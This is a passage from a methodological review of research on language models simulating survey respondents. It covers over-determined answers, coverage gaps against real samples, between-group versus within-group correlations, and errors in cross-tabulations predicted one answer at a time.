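*Answering the persona, not the person* (November 2026) examines a related rigidity in two closed models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini. The researchers built profiles of 14,000 European Social Survey respondents, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each profile listed the person's country, nine background facts and their real answers to 21 questions about personal values, such as how much they care about nature or following rules. The models then answered 15 other questions as that person, one per prompt.

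The researchers fitted the same type of regression to the people's answers and to the models' answers, to see how well the profile predicted each. They put the results on a common scale:

variation explained by the profile = R² × variance of the simulated answers / variance of the real answers

R² is the share of a set of answers' own variance that the regression predicts. The profile explained 0.192 of the variation for real people, which is also their R², compared with 0.617 for Gemini and 0.468 for GPT-5-mini. The paper calls this over-determination, meaning that a profile determines the simulated answer much more strongly than a real person's.

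Rigid predictions can still be good ones, because the best possible guess from a profile is the average answer of people who share it. An ideal predictor would therefore predict the same answer for all of them. But its predictions would differ between profiles only as much as the real averages do, which is about 0.192 on this scale. Gemini's predictions differed more than three times as much. In an invented example, people who care a lot about nature might average 7 out of 10 on personal responsibility for climate change, and other people 5. An ideal predictor would answer 7 and 5, while an over-determined simulation might answer 8 and 4.

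The models also gave too much weight to whichever value was closest in meaning to the question, and too little to country. This is similar to copying but milder, in that the model treats a related answer as if it nearly settled the new one. On responsibility for climate change, caring for nature accounted for 62% of what the profile explained in GPT-5-mini's answers, but only 25% in people's, where country mattered more (32%). Averaged over all 15 questions, country's share was 32% for people, 14% for Gemini and 9% for GPT-5-mini. The models' answers had correlations of only 0.28 (Gemini) and 0.26 (GPT-5-mini) with those of the real person, compared with 0.44 for a regression trained on other people's answers.

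Measurement noise makes people look less predictable than they are, but it is unlikely to explain why their answers are less predictable than GPT-5-mini's. For people to be as predictable as the model, noise would have to account for more than three quarters of the variation in a typical human answer.

Running the same prompt again does not restore the missing variety. When GPT-5-mini answered three times for each of 1,000 of the profiles, pairs of answers were identical 70.5% of the time. The variation between runs was only 12% as large as the variation in real people's answers that their profiles don't explain.

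In another experiment, the researchers removed the three most influential items from each profile. This roughly halved the variation that the profile explained, from 0.427 to 0.230. The model's answers became less varied, with the share of its most common answer rising from 45% to 55%. The model also gave the remaining items more weight. A researcher who shows a model fewer answers may therefore get equally firm predictions from weaker evidence, with no sign in the output that anything is missing.

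Over-determination is most harmful in simulations of individuals and in cross-tabulations, which break down the answers to one question by the answers to another. For example, a table of climate attitudes by concern for nature would exaggerate the gap between more and less concerned respondents if the model had seen their answers about nature. The paper describes simulated respondents as suitable for comparing broad segments of a population, but the size of any difference between segments needs to be checked against real data.

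A separate error, in the models' average answers, affects estimates for a single question more. These averages were off by 0.44 standard deviations for one model and 0.50 for the other. In GPT-5-mini's simulation, 89% of people were "quite interested" in politics, compared with 33% of the real people.

### Whether anyone real resembles the simulated people

If a model uses the same few values to answer every question, its answers will move together too much. *Answering the persona, not the person* measures this with an effective number of dimensions, which it calculates from the eigenvalues (λ) of the table of correlations between the questions:

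effective dimensions = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

With 15 questions, the result is 15 if all the answers are unrelated and 1 if they all move together perfectly. It was 9.7 for the real people, 5.0 for Gemini and 5.3 for GPT-5-mini.

*Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (October 2026) compares whole respondents more directly. It treats a person's answers to all questions as a single point, and measures the distance between two people as their average difference per question. Its respondent coverage gap compares two such distances:

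coverage gap = distance from real people to the nearest simulated person / distance from real people to the nearest other real person

Each distance is the 95th percentile, so 95% of the real people have a neighbour at least that close. Suppose that on a survey of 100 yes-or-no questions, 95% of the real people differ from the nearest other real person on at most 20 answers, and 95% differ from the nearest simulated person on at most 25. The coverage gap is then 25/20, or 1.25. A score of 1 means that the simulated people match the real people as well as a second sample of real people would.

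The researchers had six models simulate Americans from hundreds of groups, each defined by up to eight traits, answering 100 questions from the World Values Survey and 100 from the American National Election Studies. The models answered one question at a time, and each prompt included up to three earlier answers that the model itself had generated for the same simulated person. No prompt included a real person's answers, so the test provides little evidence about how models use answers taken from a survey.

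Two statistical baselines provide a comparison for the scores. The first, independent sampling, draws each answer from the group's real percentages and ignores any link between questions. The second, a Gaussian copula, also reproduces the links between pairs of questions. It draws one number per question from bell curves that are correlated in the same way as people's answers, then converts each number into an answer using cut-off points that give the real percentages.

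| Source of the simulated people | World Values Survey | Election survey |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 1.272 | 1.370 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.218 | 1.353 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 1.273 | 1.347 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 1.199 | 1.332 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.269 | 1.346 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.275 | 1.277 |
| Independent sampling | 1.158 | 1.250 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.041 | 1.091 |
| Second sample of real people | 1.001 | 1.000 |

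All six models did worse than independent sampling, which assumes no connection between a person's answers. But both baselines, independent sampling and the copula, used real answers to the same questions, which the models did not have, and some of the models' error came from wrong percentages. When the researchers adjusted each question's simulated answers to match the real percentages, the scores improved to between 1.13 and 1.15 on the World Values Survey and between 1.18 and 1.23 on the election survey. These scores are better than independent sampling's and worse than the copula's, so the models had captured some of the real links between answers.

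Showing models all of a simulated person's earlier answers, instead of up to three, reduced the coverage gap for every model on both surveys. In a smaller set of groups, GPT-5.4 nano's gap fell from 1.270 to 1.231 on the World Values Survey and from 1.390 to 1.328 on the election survey. Two of the 12 combinations of model and survey became clearly better than independent sampling, but none matched the copula.

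For GPT-5.4 nano on the World Values Survey, the longer histories also produced more simulated people whose combinations of answers were unlike anyone's in the sample. The reverse ratio, which measures how far the simulated people are from the nearest real person, rose from 0.99 to 1.12. An odd answer early in a generated history may influence every answer that follows. A history of real answers would not have that problem, at least for the answers it contains.

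A poor coverage gap matters most to someone who wants individual respondents, for instance to sort customers into types. It doesn't necessarily affect the estimate for a single question, since independent sampling gets each question's percentages right but still has a coverage gap well above 1.

### Correlations between groups and within them

In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (January 2026), Williams, Weeber and colleagues found that matching a group's answers to single questions more closely does not guarantee more realistic links between those answers. They simulated ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives, with two versions of the small open model Phi-3, neither of which was given any survey answers. One version used a prompt naming the group, and the other, OpinionGPT, was further trained on Reddit posts by members of each group.

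OpinionGPT came closer to the real distributions than prompting did for eight of the ten groups. The researchers then calculated each group's average answer to every question, and the correlation between each pair of questions across the ten groups. Both methods matched the real pattern of correlations poorly. Prompting scored 0.158 and OpinionGPT scored 0.090, compared with 0.999 when one half of the real data was compared with the other. However, OpinionGPT had the smaller average error in the size of the correlations.

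This test can't show whether individuals combine their answers realistically. If conservatives agree more than liberals with both of two statements, the group averages will correlate even if the two answers are unrelated within each group. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* proves that shuffling each question's answers among the members of a group doesn't change the score. In the paper's data, independent sampling scored 0.994 on the World Values Survey, and the real data scored 0.995. Williams and colleagues' score is therefore useful for comparing groups, but a good result would not validate a cross-tabulation of two answers within a group.

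### One real answer at a time

*Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) examines how well Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that returns a probability for each answer option, predicts the relationship between the same people's answers to different questions. Wu and Xiao used 20 two-option questions from five Pew surveys. They described the survey's population to Jev, gave it a respondent's answer to one question and asked for the probabilities on another. They then combined these probabilities with the real percentages for the first question to predict a cross-tabulation. The table shows the total variation distance between the predicted and real cross-tabulations over all four combinations of answers.

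| Known answer | Target | Without the known answer | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a savings account | Has a retirement account | 0.133 | 0.047 |
| Has a savings account | Has medical debt | 0.081 | 0.040 |
| Race relations in 2050 | Public education in 2050 | 0.234 | 0.120 |
| Race relations in 2050 | Political division in 2050 | 0.175 | 0.042 |

A single real answer removed about half of the error or more in all four cases. However, better predictions did not always reproduce the strength of the link between answers. Wu and Xiao measured strength with the odds ratio, which is 1 for unrelated answers and moves further from 1 as the link gets stronger. The odds ratio between views on whether the economic system is fair and views on corporate profits was 6.7 in the survey and 9.9 in Jev's predictions, even though knowing the first answer had improved the predictions of the second. The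 odds ratio between views on race relations and public education was 7.5 in the survey but only 2.6 in the predictions, so no single correction would fix both errors.

In one case the known answer made predictions worse. Among men who said that traditional values describe them well, 56% thought men and women have similar abilities at work, but Jev predicted 16%. Among other men, 78% thought so, and Jev predicted 81%. A researcher who cross-tabulated Jev's answers would report a gap of 65 points between the two groups, when the real gap is 22. Jev estimated the percentage for the whole population almost exactly, so checking that figure would not have revealed the problem.

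Wu and Xiao also built complete simulated respondents by feeding Jev's generated answers back in as known ones. In the survey, 28% of people had both credit-card debt and a car loan, compared with 16% of the simulated people. Correct percentages for each kind of debt would not have guaranteed the correct overlap, because they allow any overlap from 0% to 41%. A bank that wanted to know how many customers have both debts would need real data on the two together.

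The order of the questions also affected the result. When Jev generated the car-loan answer before the credit-card answer instead of after it, 8.8% of the simulated population ended up with a different combination of answers. In a set of questions about race, 11.9% did, so at least one of the two orders must be wrong by about 6% or more. These results come from a few selected questions and one version of Jev. Anyone who generates respondents one answer at a time can run the same check without any survey data, but agreement between the two orders would not show that either is right. On the race questions, a simpler method that gives the same result in any order still had an error of 23%.
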